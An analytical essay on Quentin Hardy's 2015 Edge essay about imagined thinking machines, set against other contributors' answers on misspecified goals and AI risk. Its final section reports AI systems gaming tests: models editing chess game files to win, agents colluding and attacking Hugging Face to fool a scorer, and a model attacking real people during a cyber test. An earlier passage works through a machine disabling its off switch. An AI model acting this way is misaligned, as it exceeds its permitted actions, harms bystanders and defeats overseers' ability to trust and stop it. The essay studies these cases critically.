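# Quentin Hardy's "The Beasts of A.I. Island" (2015)

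## What does Hardy's essay argue?

Quentin Hardy's *The Beasts of A.I. Island* (2015) is an essay about why people imagine thinking machines as killers or saviours. Hardy, then deputy technology editor of The New York Times, compares these imagined machines to the monsters on medieval maps. He thinks they reflect the people who imagine them, and that the real novelty is what computers are doing to people.

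Hardy wrote the essay for Edge, a website where the literary agent John Brockman gathered scientists and writers. By its own account, Edge grew out of the Reality Club, whose members met from 1981 to 1996 in Chinese restaurants, lofts and living rooms to have their ideas challenged. For the yearly Edge question, Brockman put one question to all his contributors and published their short answers together. The format was modeled on a failed artwork by James Lee Byars, who in 1971 wanted to shut a hundred brilliant people in a room to question one another. He telephoned his candidates, and seventy hung up. Brockman's online version ran until 2018. According to Why Evolution Is True's *This year's Edge question* (2018), he closed the series by asking everyone for a last question.

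Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) opens with Brockman's prompt and collects the 186 answers to it. He wrote that the old debate over whether computers can "really" think had led to a newer one about how to deal with them. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work), the astronomer Martin Rees on humanity's "final hour", and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had recently warned that full AI could end the human race. Brockman also told contributors to leave science fiction and the movies behind, and wondered whether the machines' society might turn out to be "our" society.

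Hardy came to the subject from business reporting. According to a biography at the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), he covered Asian energy markets from Tokyo, then Japan's banking crisis and Silicon Valley for The Wall Street Journal, and then was an editor at Forbes. He joined the Times in August 2011, according to *Quentin Hardy*, a conference biography on Sched. There he wrote about data, sensors and cloud computing, which means renting remote computers over the internet.

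Two of Hardy's Times pieces contain ideas that return in the essay. In "When Tech Turns Nouns Into Verbs", which Afflictor's *It Is Made To Be Contingent, Changing With Every Download And Update* excerpts, he wrote that what people still call a phone has stopped being one. It is also a camera and a chess board, it sends its owner's location to retailers, and it changes with every update. The other piece, from April 2014, was about the loss of anonymity in cities. Brasuell (2014), in *Big Data's Victory Over Anonymity*, quotes Hardy as saying that people now have "an exceptional awareness of where we are going", as if city dwellers in 1880 had known that electric light would soon light up the night.

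### Monsters on the map

The essay opens with the creatures that medieval mapmakers put in lands they knew only by rumour, including men with their heads in their bodies and men who were part dog or part lion. Hardy doesn't name them, but the headless people are the Blemmyes and the dog-headed people are the Cynocephali. Both appear on the map of about 1300 in Hereford Cathedral. The map's website, The Mappa Mundi, shows a Blemmye in Africa with a spear and a shield, and recounts stories of dog-headed men who barked when they spoke and could turn from tender to savage in a minute. According to Atlas Obscura, Pliny the Elder wrote of the Blemmyes in 77 AD as a North African tribe with eyes and mouths in their chests, and Shakespeare mentioned them in *Othello*.

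Hardy calls such beasts "useful fictions". They combined man and animal to give shape to what people hoped and feared might live in the unknown. He argues that conscious machines combine man and machine to do the same for a new unknown, a world transformed by computing. Hardy writes that if these creatures could sing, "they would sing songs of us."

Scholarship on the maps gives this some support. *Monstrous Races in the Medieval English Psalter World Map* (Przygodzka, 2024) examines a thirteenth-century map, less than ten centimetres across, that shows fourteen monstrous peoples along the southern edge of Africa. Many such creatures mixed human and animal parts, and Przygodzka argues that English Christians used them to define who "we" were. She adds that this boundary was not firm. Augustine had allowed that these peoples, if they were rational and mortal, might descend from the first man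 and so be open to salvation. A medieval reader could therefore ask whether a dog-headed man belonged inside the circle of human sympathy, which is roughly what Brockman's prompt asked about AIs.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Hardy makes two small slips: he speaks of mariners' maps and primitive sailing technology, though the Hereford and Psalter maps were religious pictures of the world and not used for navigation, and he treats the Blemmyes as hybrids of man and animal, though they are men with their parts rearranged. More importantly, the fears differ. The medievalist Alixe Bovey, quoted by Atlas Obscura, writes that the monsters were exciting and exotic but, being so far away, "did not seem to cause their medieval audience much anxiety." People who fear AI fear something near at hand, which known companies and laboratories are trying to build. A traveller could also, in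 principle, go to Africa and look for headless men, but nobody can visit the future to look for conscious machines, whose existence depends partly on what people decide to make. The map shows how people imagine the unknown, but it can't settle whether such machines will exist.

### What the feared machine would need

Hardy describes two imagined beasts. Pessimists imagine a machine that studies humanity and sentences it to death, which he later calls malevolent AI. Optimists imagine benevolent AI, a machine that enlightens and comforts people. He says that neither "has much evidence of becoming real". He is careful not to call the machines impossible, but he doesn't survey the evidence or name Bostrom, Rees, Hawking or anyone else whose reasons he might have weighed. Much of the essay still depends on this claim, because only readers who already think the machines are fictions will be content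 to ask what they symbolise.

Hardy asks what kind of "intelligence" could look at mankind and want it dead. Skill at chess is not enough for Hardy. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, had that skill, but in Hardy's view its only effect on the world was to give people a new reason to admire its engineers. He finds it far more interesting that the beings on the island "feel like playing chess." They enjoy mental effort and suffer when they are bored.

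Hardy writes that to build such a being, programmers would have to write software that is aware of having a single finite life, and that life would have to matter to some "elusive self". The being would go nearly mad from lack of stimulation, which it might find in chess or in killing mankind. It would want to explain itself and to judge others. Like people, it would feel slightly apart from the rest of reality, sense that something is wrong, and constantly want to fix it.

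Hardy's argument so far is roughly that a machine that wanted humanity dead would have to be able to want things, and that wanting, in the relevant sense, requires feeling, boredom and a knowledge of death. Nobody knows how to put these into software, so he considers a murderous machine a remote prospect. The argument depends mainly on the premise that wanting requires these things, which Hardy illustrates but does not argue for. Other contributors that year held that a machine can do harm without any desires of its own. His examples also leave a large gap between a program that only plays chess and a restless, mortal, self-conscious being much like a gifted human. He does not discuss a system with wide abilities and no inner life.

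Hardy then asks "why worry about malevolent A.I.?", given how hard the programming would be and the dangers that technology already poses. He argues that plagues that cross between species, the extreme depletion of resources, global warming and nuclear war will threaten people more "for decades to come, at least".

This comparison is a weaker claim than the rhetorical question suggests. One danger can be smaller than four others and still deserve attention, just as a town may prepare for floods even if fires kill more people there. To get from "less threatening" to "not worth worrying about", Hardy would need some reason to think that attention is limited and that concern about AI takes it away from the other dangers. That may be true, but he does not say so. The passage also contains the essay's only roughly dated forecast about machines.

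### Two portraits of the same sitter

Having set aside malevolent AI as a practical concern, Hardy explains why people imagine it anyway. The threats he considers real are ones that people cause or worsen with their cleverness and their tools. He concludes that malevolent AI is "a proxy for us, at our rational peak, confidently killing ourselves." He calls the fear Promethean, after the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire for mankind and suffered for it. The imagined machine reasons perfectly and destroys humanity. A civilisation that uses excellent physics to build nuclear weapons is doing something similar, and on Hardy's reading people find this easier to face when they picture it as a robot.

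Hardy explains the fantasy of a kindly machine differently. A highly intelligent AI would have considerable autonomy and might take an interest in anything, yet people imagine it turning its intellect toward them. Hardy notes that the murderous machine also "is interested in us", but in the wrong way. Both fantasies flatter the people who have them, because in both the greatest mind in existence is preoccupied with humanity.

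Hardy's observation about vanity is the sharpest in the essay, and it may have implications he doesn't pursue. If it is vain to assume that the machine would care, then the least vain thing to imagine is a machine that does not care either way. Hardy does not include such a machine in the essay. The medieval maps showed a related vanity. According to St John's College, Cambridge's *Mappae Mundi*, mapmakers who filled the unknown regions with monsters and savages implied that Europeans were the only civilised people.

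### The beings within

In the last third of the essay, Hardy turns from what people imagine to what he thinks is happening. He writes that both beasts reflect a deeper truth about how computing affects its users. By augmenting themselves with computers, he argues, people are turning into new beings, "monsters to our former selves".

Augmentation here means the extension of human abilities by machines. In a Times interview with Hardy, which Afflictor excerpts, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly said that an Uber driver is an augmented taxi driver because the phone always shows the driver where things are. He said the passenger is augmented too, because the passenger knows when the car will arrive. The phone expands what ordinary people can know and do without effort, though nothing has been put in their bodies.

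Hardy says humans have altered their consciousness many times over some 50,000 years: they took up the idea of an afterlife, then monotheism, became a culture of print, and learned how small their place in the cosmos is. The present change differs in its speed and in people's awareness that they are undergoing it. Hardy wrote about this awareness in his 2014 article on cities, and here he extends the idea to the whole species.

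Hardy draws his evidence from the previous ten years. Instant communication had removed barriers of time and distance. Computer translation and the sharing of images had weakened the barrier of language, though Hardy goes too far when he says that language "no longer divides us". Internet search and open-source technology, which anyone can use and alter, had given people a power to work collectively that they hardly understood. He weighs these gains against the disappearance of privacy and the tracking of people to steer their movements and desires. He suspects that constant social connection, trivial as it looks, could end solitude and even the idea of a self. He also briefly mentions that robots and the sharing economy were changing economic ideas.

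Hardy concludes that people are building new intelligent beings, but "building them within ourselves". He argues that this intelligence counts as artificial only while it is new, and that people will just call it intelligence once it becomes dominant. The word "phone", which he discusses in his Times article, similarly stayed the same while the device changed. The machines on the island thus stand for what people fear they may become "within a few generations". Hardy hopes that our descendants will still feel some kinship with us, and even share the loneliness he regards as a source of human creativity.

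Hardy then writes the essay's pivotal line: "We have met the A.I., and it is us." He is adapting "We have met the enemy and he is us", from Walt Kelly's comic strip *Pogo*. Kelly put those words on a poster for the first Earth Day, in 1970, over a picture of Pogo the possum amid human litter. He was parodying Oliver Hazard Perry, the American naval commander who reported a victory over the British in 1813 by writing that he had met the enemy "and they are ours". Hardy keeps Kelly's joke that people looking for an enemy find themselves, and the echo of Earth Day is apt because he has just listed global warming and depleted resources among the real dangers. But by replacing "the enemy" with "the A.I.", he makes the line less damning, since he is describing a transformation he half welcomes rather than human guilt. He closes by remarking that people long for transcendence without wanting to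 change too much.

### Does the argument hold together?

An obvious objection is that Hardy explains where a fear came from and treats the explanation as a refutation. Philosophers call judging a belief by its origin the genetic fallacy. Hardy's own list of serious threats shows why this is a mistake. It includes nuclear weapons, which are real even though much older stories of the world ending in fire have surely coloured how people imagine nuclear war.

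The origin of a belief can still bear on whether to hold it. If people would have come to believe in headless men whether or not there were any, and nobody has other grounds for the belief, then they have no good reason to keep it, although headless men might exist. Belief in the monsters on the maps fails this test because the only evidence for them was old books and travellers' tales. For AI, the test requires showing that the fear has no support apart from Promethean dread. Hardy addresses that requirement with his remark about "much evidence" and his account of what a feeling machine would need. But Bostrom's case for worry, which Brockman had pointed to, consisted of arguments about how capable machines would behave. Those arguments might be bad, but to show that, one has to examine them rather than explain why people find them gripping.

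Hardy's method could also be used against him. He fears that connection will end solitude and that tracking will control desire, and someone could trace those fears to his years of reporting on sensors and data. A reader would learn something about Hardy from this, but very little about privacy.

A second problem is that the essay uses "intelligence" in two senses. When Hardy asks what it would take for a machine to want humanity dead, intelligence means having an inner life, with boredom, mortality and a self. When he says that people are building intelligent beings within themselves, he means humans who use search engines and translation software. Computers gave these people more memory, faster communication and better information, but they already had inner lives. If added ability is enough to make a new intelligent being, then Deep Blue's ability deserved more respect than Hardy gave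 it. If an inner life is required, then computers have not yet built a new intelligence within anyone. The closing line relies on both senses, because the A.I. that "is us" is not the A.I. that Hardy had said there was little evidence for.

In *When Tech Turns Nouns Into Smarter Nouns*, published in The American Scholar, Jess Love made a similar complaint about Hardy's article on nouns and verbs. Love pointed out that many verbs, such as "rest" and "stay", are not active, and that nouns such as "train" and "explosion" name things that are not static. Without the grammatical terms, Hardy was saying that objects would become more active, which is a reasonable but more modest claim. The last line of "The Beasts of A.I. Island" also becomes more modest when put plainly. It means that computers are changing people a great deal and that stories about thinking machines express unease about it.

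The unease also shifts. Midway through the essay, malevolent AI stands for present-day humans destroying themselves with weapons and waste. By the end, the beasts stand for future humans whom computers have changed beyond recognition. These worries are different, because a species might change itself profoundly without killing anyone, or destroy itself while its inner life stayed the same. Hardy connects them with the phrase "deeper truth" but does not explain how one leads to the other.

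Hardy's essay can be read more generously as mainly a diagnosis of how people imagine thinking machines, with its forecast secondary. Brockman had asked what people think about such machines, and a study of the images in people's heads is a fair answer. Hardy says outright that a lack of evidence does not make the machines uninteresting. He also states his doubts about them before he offers any psychology, so he is not, strictly speaking, inferring that the fear is false from where it came from. On this reading, the charge of fallacy mostly fails. The diagnosis could be correct even if dangerous AI arrives, since people may project themselves onto something that really exists.

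Much of the essay holds up on this reading, including the point about vanity and the claim that augmentation deserves more notice than it gets. The reading helps less with the middle of the essay, where Hardy asks why anyone should worry about malevolent AI and answers with a ranking of dangers meant to hold for decades. The ranking is advice about what to worry about, and whether it was good advice depends on what machines turn out to be able to do.

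## How does it compare with other answers given that year?

Edge published Hardy's essay beside answers from psychologists, roboticists, philosophers and AI researchers, several of whom discussed the issues on which his argument is weakest. None of them was replying to him, because contributors did not see the other responses before submitting their own, according to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2015) in *Edge Essay*.

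Some contributors, however, already knew one another's work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies smarter-than-human AI, compiled a guide to the computer scientists' answers. *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* lists Omohundro and Stuart Russell as MIRI advisers and Eliezer Yudkowsky as a MIRI researcher. So when Russell and Yudkowsky make the same argument, their views are not fully independent.

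### Whose psychology is it?

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker shared Hardy's view that the murderous machine is a portrait of its makers. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) argues that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal comes from somewhere else. Despots want to dominate because of how natural selection shaped the human brain, and a machine that solves problems need not share that history. Pinker finds it telling that few prophets imagine AI developing "along female lines", with great ability and no wish to conquer anyone.

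Pinker and Hardy agree that the A.I. monster people imagine resembles humans, but they disagree about intelligence. Hardy ties an intelligence "like ours" to feeling, boredom and a sense that something is amiss. Pinker thinks a machine could be brilliant and want nothing in particular, a possibility that he finds reassuring and that Hardy's essay leaves out.

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2015), in *The Age Of The New Machines*, also separates intelligence from motives and traces the human desire for power to primate evolution. But he expects machines to have, at least initially, the motives of the companies, governments and other groups that use them. AI would make a company with a harmful business model more dangerous, and it would make an organisation that helps people better at helping. Bach considers existing societies wasteful and unsustainable, and he warns that AI could make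 their destructive tendencies more efficient. Hardy calls malevolent AI a proxy for people who destroy themselves with their own cleverness, while Bach sees AI as one of the tools they use to do it.

W. Daniel Hillis, a computer scientist and inventor, expected roughly what Pinker thought far-fetched. Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, predicted that thinking machines would be ambitious and "hungry for power", both physical and computational. He compared them to governments and corporations, which imperfect people designed to serve the common good. These organisations developed goals of their own, and people no longer fully understand or control them, but can't feed a population of seven billion without them. Hillis thought thinking machines would be "like that, only more so." He also called the machines "more than metaphors", which is a good reply to Hardy, though Hillis wasn't responding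 to him.

Hillis's comparison with corporations makes a decent case that machines' goals may drift, since companies do drift from their founders' purposes, often without anyone intending it. His case that the machines will be ambitious is weak. Companies consist of people, who bring their primate ambitions to work, so Pinker could say that a corporation's drive for power comes from its staff. Hillis's other reason is that it is in the nature of intelligence to grow, which he asserts without argument.

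The psychologist Christopher Chabris (2015), in *Why Is It Hard To Think About Thinking Machines?*, explains how the projection happens, which neither Hardy nor Pinker does. Humans have an evolved ability to reason about what other people believe and feel, which psychologists call theory of mind. It operates even when no mind is present, so people who watch triangles and squares move around a screen see love and betrayal. People have no such instinct for machines, so they ask what a machine would do if it were a person. Noga Arikha (2015), of the Warburg Institute, adds that no single person can master today's technologies any more, and is not surprised that people imagine them as creatures. If Chabris is right, intuition could lead people to expect malice from a machine that has none, and also to relax too soon once they learn that it has none.

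The likeness could also have a practical cause. The neuroscientist Kate Jeffery imagined building machines without human faults and asked what they would need to live among people. They would have to tell friends from strangers and predict behaviour from experience, which brings them close to prejudice. They would probably need to lie a little, because other people's machines would, and they would need curiosity, partly to avoid boredom. She ended up with copies of humans, "faults included, except smarter and with better memories." Hardy treats boredom as a mark of an inner life that nobody knows how to program, while Jeffery treats it as a problem engineers would run into and leaves open whether the machine would feel anything.

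### Danger without desire

Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals is less comforting if someone gives the machine a slightly wrong goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in his answer on Edge. The usual aim in AI, he explains, is to build machines that maximise expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a higher number means a better outcome. In symbols, the machine works out this sum for each action *a*:

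EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Here P(*s* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to outcome *s*, U(*s*) is the value of that outcome, and the sum covers all the outcomes. The machine takes the action with the highest total. Researchers had become much better at estimating the probabilities and searching through the actions, but neither improvement corrects U, which the designers supply. This is why Russell remarked that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions." A machine whose U depended only on the number of paper clips might invent incredible technologies and use them to turn all the matter it could reach into paper clips.

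Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, describes an AI that learns its values from pictures of happy, smiling people. It begins by making people smile, and later, when it is clever enough, fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces. A smaller version of his example is easy to put into numbers. Suppose engineers want a machine to make the people of a town happy. Happiness is hard to measure, so they give the machine one point for each smile its cameras detect. It has three possible actions:

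| Action | Smiles detected | People made happy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Play dull music | 20 | 20 |
| Tell good jokes | 500 | 500 |
| Cover the walls with tiny printed smiles | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The first model can't use a printer, so it tells jokes. The score and the town's happiness rise together, and the engineers conclude that they chose the right goal. A later model can use a printer, and it covers the walls. Its predictions and arithmetic are correct, but the engineers gave it a misspecified goal, meaning one that differs from what they intended, so pursuing it well can do harm.

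Pinker asks why an intelligent system would disable its safeguards: "Why would it want to?" The same example suggests an answer. Suppose the machine predicts a 90 per cent chance that its owners will switch it off before it has printed anything. Its expected score for printing is then 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 100,000. If it can disable the switch first, its expected score is 1,000,000, so it will do so even without ambition or a fear of death. This assumes that the machine can plan ahead, predict what its owners will do and get access to the switch, and that its score doesn't reward it for leaving the switch alone.

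Pinker would dispute those assumptions. He thought it "bizarre" to suppose that roboticists, unlike the makers of table saws and food processors, would not build in safeguards. He said progress was slow and people would learn from each small step. Yudkowsky worried that people could learn the wrong lesson from the early steps. In the example, every test before the printer would have gone well. He thought people might have to get the goal right the first time they built something smarter than themselves.

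More intelligence would not necessarily help, because the machine might understand that the engineers wanted happy people but isn't rewarded for giving them what they wanted. Yudkowsky draws on the philosopher David Hume, who noticed in 1739 that writers move from describing how the world is to saying how it ought to be without explaining the step. Yudkowsky says that for any mind that prefers a happy civilisation to a heap of paper clips, one can describe a slightly different mind with the opposite preference.

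Bostrom (2015), whose book on superintelligence had prompted much of the debate, did not repeat its argument in his short answer, *A Difficult Topic*. He wrote that the chance of a good outcome depended mainly on how hard it is to control a superintelligent machine. He said recent work suggested that this was harder than one might have supposed, though an easy solution could still turn up. He also complained that people tend to turn any complex new idea into "a familiar cliché". Hardy's medieval monsters are fresher than most clichés, but they also fit a new argument into an old story.

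The argument from misspecified goals is the most damaging to Hardy's essay. Hardy argues that it is difficult to program a being with boredom, mortality and a self, and so asks why anyone should worry about malevolent AI. Russell and Yudkowsky could agree that this is difficult, since the machine they worry about needs none of those things. Yudkowsky says that the scenario he worries about "isn't AIs spontaneously developing emotional resentment for humans." Hardy shows, at most, that one kind of dangerous machine is remote.

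A defender of Hardy might reply that a machine can't become so capable without an inner life. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gives this reply some support in *What If They Need To Suffer?* (2015). He suggests that humans are "smart because we hurt", and asks whether good AI would also need fragile hardware and a conflict with its own impermanence. This is close to Hardy's restless being with one finite life. But Metzinger leaves open whether there can be "real intelligence without an existential concern".

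In *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, thought that human-level intelligence requires awareness of the world and perhaps a sense of purpose, but he saw no obvious reason why it should require the capacity to suffer. He found it easy to imagine a machine that did all the intellectual work of humans "coldly and without feeling." He also asked whether a machine might, in some sense, suffer if people frustrated its every goal. Even then, the suffering would follow from having goals, whereas Hardy's argument requires that a machine be able to suffer before it can pursue a goal.

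A better defence is that Hardy was writing about malevolence, and a machine that prints smiles isn't malevolent. The defender can add that a misspecified goal is a human mistake, made by clever people who measured the wrong thing, which fits well with Hardy's picture of clever people destroying themselves. But if the runaway machine is another case of people endangering themselves with technology, it belongs on Hardy's list of real dangers, next to nuclear war, and he can't use that list to dismiss it.

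None of this shows that disaster is likely, and Russell did not think it was inevitable. He proposed that machines learn human values by observing what people do. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee would learn that coffee is sometimes desirable, without coming to desire it. Machines have plenty of records of human behaviour to learn from, and companies can make money from robots that behave well. A cautious machine could ask people what they wanted before doing anything serious. Hardy thought people flatter themselves when they imagine a great intellect taking an interest in them, but Russell's robot, a modest form of benevolent AI, attends to its owner because its engineers built it to.

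### How near did it seem?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks was much more dismissive than Hardy. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he wrote that fears of runaway AI "are not even remotely well grounded." He thought people who saw a machine perform one task assumed it had the general competence of a person who could do the same. A program of the time could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it did not know how a baby's parts fit together. It could have mistaken a grotesque collage of those parts for a baby, and it could not have told a robot where to hold the bottle. Brooks said that expecting runaway AI because of such programs was like expecting warp drives because car engines had improved.

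Brooks and Hardy both use chess as an example, but they find different things missing from the machine. Hardy says that it doesn't feel like playing. Brooks says that it can't explain its moves in general terms, can't teach and doesn't know that it is playing a game. Engineers might supply much of what Brooks finds missing without giving the machine any feelings, so his doubts depend on the state of the technology in a way that Hardy's do not. Brooks also admits that progress is hard to predict. Deep learning grew out of a thirty-year-old method that many researchers had been sure was a dead end. "They were wrong," he writes. That admission is hard to reconcile with his confidence about the next few decades.

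The founders of the AI company DeepMind, by then part of Google, also thought some people had become too optimistic about the pace of progress. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) said that human-level AI was not just around the corner and that the remaining problems would take "a generation of talented researchers". They also disliked Hollywood's doomsday images. But they wanted people to think very seriously about safety, and welcomed the delay because it gave researchers time to do so. Pinker, who joked that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away "just as it always has been", also pointed to the long time available for planning, and concluded that the fears were "a waste of emotional energy."

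The respondents disagreed more about what to do before general-purpose AI arrived than about when it would arrive. The physicist Anthony Aguirre put its chance at about 1 per cent within ten years and 10 per cent within thirty, and called these odds unusually low. He was still "deeply pessimistic" about what would happen by default if it came. He pointed out that nobody would have built the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, if it had a 1 per cent chance of making black holes that swallowed the world. Yudkowsky borrowed Russell's example that few people would be unconcerned if aliens announced they would arrive in sixty years. Russell himself recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy, and that Leo Szilárd thought of the neutron chain reaction less than twenty-four hours later.

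Hardy's ranking of dangers seems poorly supported compared with Aguirre's reasoning. Hardy gives no odds, even rough ones, and doesn't say how much harm he thinks the machines could do if they arrived. Szilárd's example doesn't show that AI was close, since many confident dismissals turn out to be right, but it is a fair warning against relying on such dismissals for safety.

### The change in people

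More contributors shared Hardy's claim that the real change is in human beings. *Welcome To Your Transhuman Self*, by the physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2015), begins with someone who leaves for work without a phone and feels a strange sense of loss. Gleiser writes that people wonder when humans will merge with machines, but "we are already transhuman." His examples include pacemakers, carbon-fibre legs, invented selves on Facebook and scientists whose computers let them tackle problems they could not have formulated before. He asks whether the future of intelligence might lie "not outside but inside the human brain", which is close to Hardy's line about building intelligent beings within ourselves.

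Gleiser expects people to become "certainly smarter, hopefully wiser", while Hardy worries that constant connection will end solitude and selfhood. Gleiser is also clearer than Hardy about what is becoming intelligent. He says technology enhances human intelligence, whereas Hardy suggests that a person with a search engine contains a new intelligent being.

Both of them write mostly as if "we" were all gaining the same powers together, but the computer scientist Ross Anderson does not. In Edge's *He Who Pays The AI, Calls The Tune*, he argues that the coming shock will be from machines that use AI "to augment our perception." People now leave digital trails, and he cites research in which software needed only four Facebook "likes" on average to tell whether someone was straight or gay. He compares this to a forest where all the animals see in black and white. When a predator arrives that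 sees in colour, half of their camouflage stops working, and they don't know which half.

Hardy mentions tracking and the loss of privacy, but he lists them as drawbacks beside the benefits of augmentation. Anderson's example shows how a tool can augment one person by exposing another. A police officer with smart glasses might see a passer-by's arrest record, and Anderson asks whether the passer-by could look up complaints of brutality against the officer. He also expects governments and advertisers to influence what people perceive through these tools, because someone has to pay for them. The augmented people Hardy describes as "monsters to our former selves" would therefore not all have equal power.

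John Markoff, who covered technology at the Times, came closest to Hardy's line that the A.I. "is us". In *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?*, Markoff (2015) wrote that "this is about us" and not about the machines, "no matter how brilliant they become." But he feared that computers would leave people less able. He cited evidence that relying on satellite navigation weakens spatial memory, and recalled the Romans who let Greek slaves think for them until they could no longer think independently. He saw young people turning to their phones for guidance on where to eat and even whom to marry. Markoff put much of the responsibility on the engineers, who could design machines as colleagues or as servants. Hardy rarely says who is causing the change he describes, so it is hard to tell from his essay what anyone could do about it.

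The philosopher Andy Clark had a more literal reason to think that the AI might be us. In *You Are What You Eat*, Clark (2015) expected general AI systems to learn from the huge record of words and pictures that people leave online. He suspected that their concepts would become more human as they learned, even if their inner workings stayed obscure. If they ever turned on people, they would do so in "all-too-familiar" ways. Clark called his idea tentative and a little playful. Hardy's essay describes the opposite influence, in which people change by using the machines.

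### Hope and fear as one portrait

Hardy was not the only contributor to treat predictions as evidence about the people who make them. In *Are We Thinking More Like Machines That Think?*, the publisher Ziyad Marar (2015) advised readers of both utopian and dystopian forecasts to follow the pointing arm back "to see who is doing the pointing." Like Hardy, he thought the important news was about human beings. He believed that people were so impressed by computation that they had begun to think more narrowly and neglect questions that have no clean answer. He offered this as a diagnosis of one culture at one moment, and did not ask what the kindly machine and the murderous machine each stand for.

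The most distinctive part of Hardy's answer is that he treats both the hopes and the fears about AI as people's projections of themselves. Pinker gave a psychological explanation only for the dystopias, and wrote that once people put those aside, the possibility of advanced AI was "exhilarating". But if projection is a reason to doubt that machines will want to kill people, it is also a reason to doubt that they will want to comfort them.

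## Does a machine need feelings to harm or help us?

Hardy thought that only a machine with an inner life could want humanity dead. In 2015, people could only argue about whether a machine needs an inner life to do harm. Since then, companies have given AI systems long tasks, and investigators have read the records of what some of those systems did when a task went badly.

### Winning at chess without playing

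In 2025 Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, ran an experiment with Hardy's own example. They put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into losing games against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. The models could also reach the files that recorded the state of the game. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 edited those files in a substantial fraction of trials instead of losing. These three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, attempted something similar only after a hint that normal play would fail.

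The beings on Hardy's island "feel like playing chess". A player who enjoyed chess would have a reason to leave the files alone, because rewriting the board ends the game, but a system that pursues only the recorded result loses nothing by rewriting it. The experiment can't show that the models felt nothing, but we can explain what they did without mentioning feelings. They had a goal and could plan well enough to find a way to reach it that the experimenters did not intend. This is a very small example of the misspecified goal that Russell and Yudkowsky described in 2015.

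The experiment is weaker evidence of how often models cheat in general, because Palisade's design put honesty in conflict with winning. A model that is losing to Stockfish has little hope of winning fairly. The experiment also harmed nobody. In July 2026, some AI agents (AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as running programs or using websites) faced a similar dilemma in which they could reach real computers.

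### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. A flaw in the test made some of their tasks impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what followed. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

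According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. They looked for ways to fool it, which led to the attack. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

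This account does not require a machine to hate people, or even to take much interest in them. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined it anyway.

The agents also behaved unlike Hardy's creature, which has one finite life. Some volunteered, or agreed when recruited, to be "sacrificial" agents, which deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. Wijk and colleagues credit such risky experiments with helping the group reach results that no agent could have reached alone. The agents' willingness to end their runs made the cheating more effective, whatever the end of a run is to an agent.

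Agents that discovered the message board often wrote as if thrilled, and one exclaimed, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Language models learn to write from human text, which is full of such outbursts, so an agent could produce these words with or without the exhilaration that Hardy thought programmers could not encode.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI tools, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so their counts are estimates. Their finding about motive comes from what agents wrote while working, which is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, though it may leave things out.

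### A correct judgment that changed nothing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, also had an incident in the same month. It had asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

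Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the episode in a simulation with no internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

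Hardy's pessimists fear a machine that acts on its verdict. Mythos 5 reached the right verdict when asked, but the verdict had no visible effect on its work. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which a model attacked. This behaviour is closer to that of the indifferent machine Hardy left off his island than to that of either beast he put on it.

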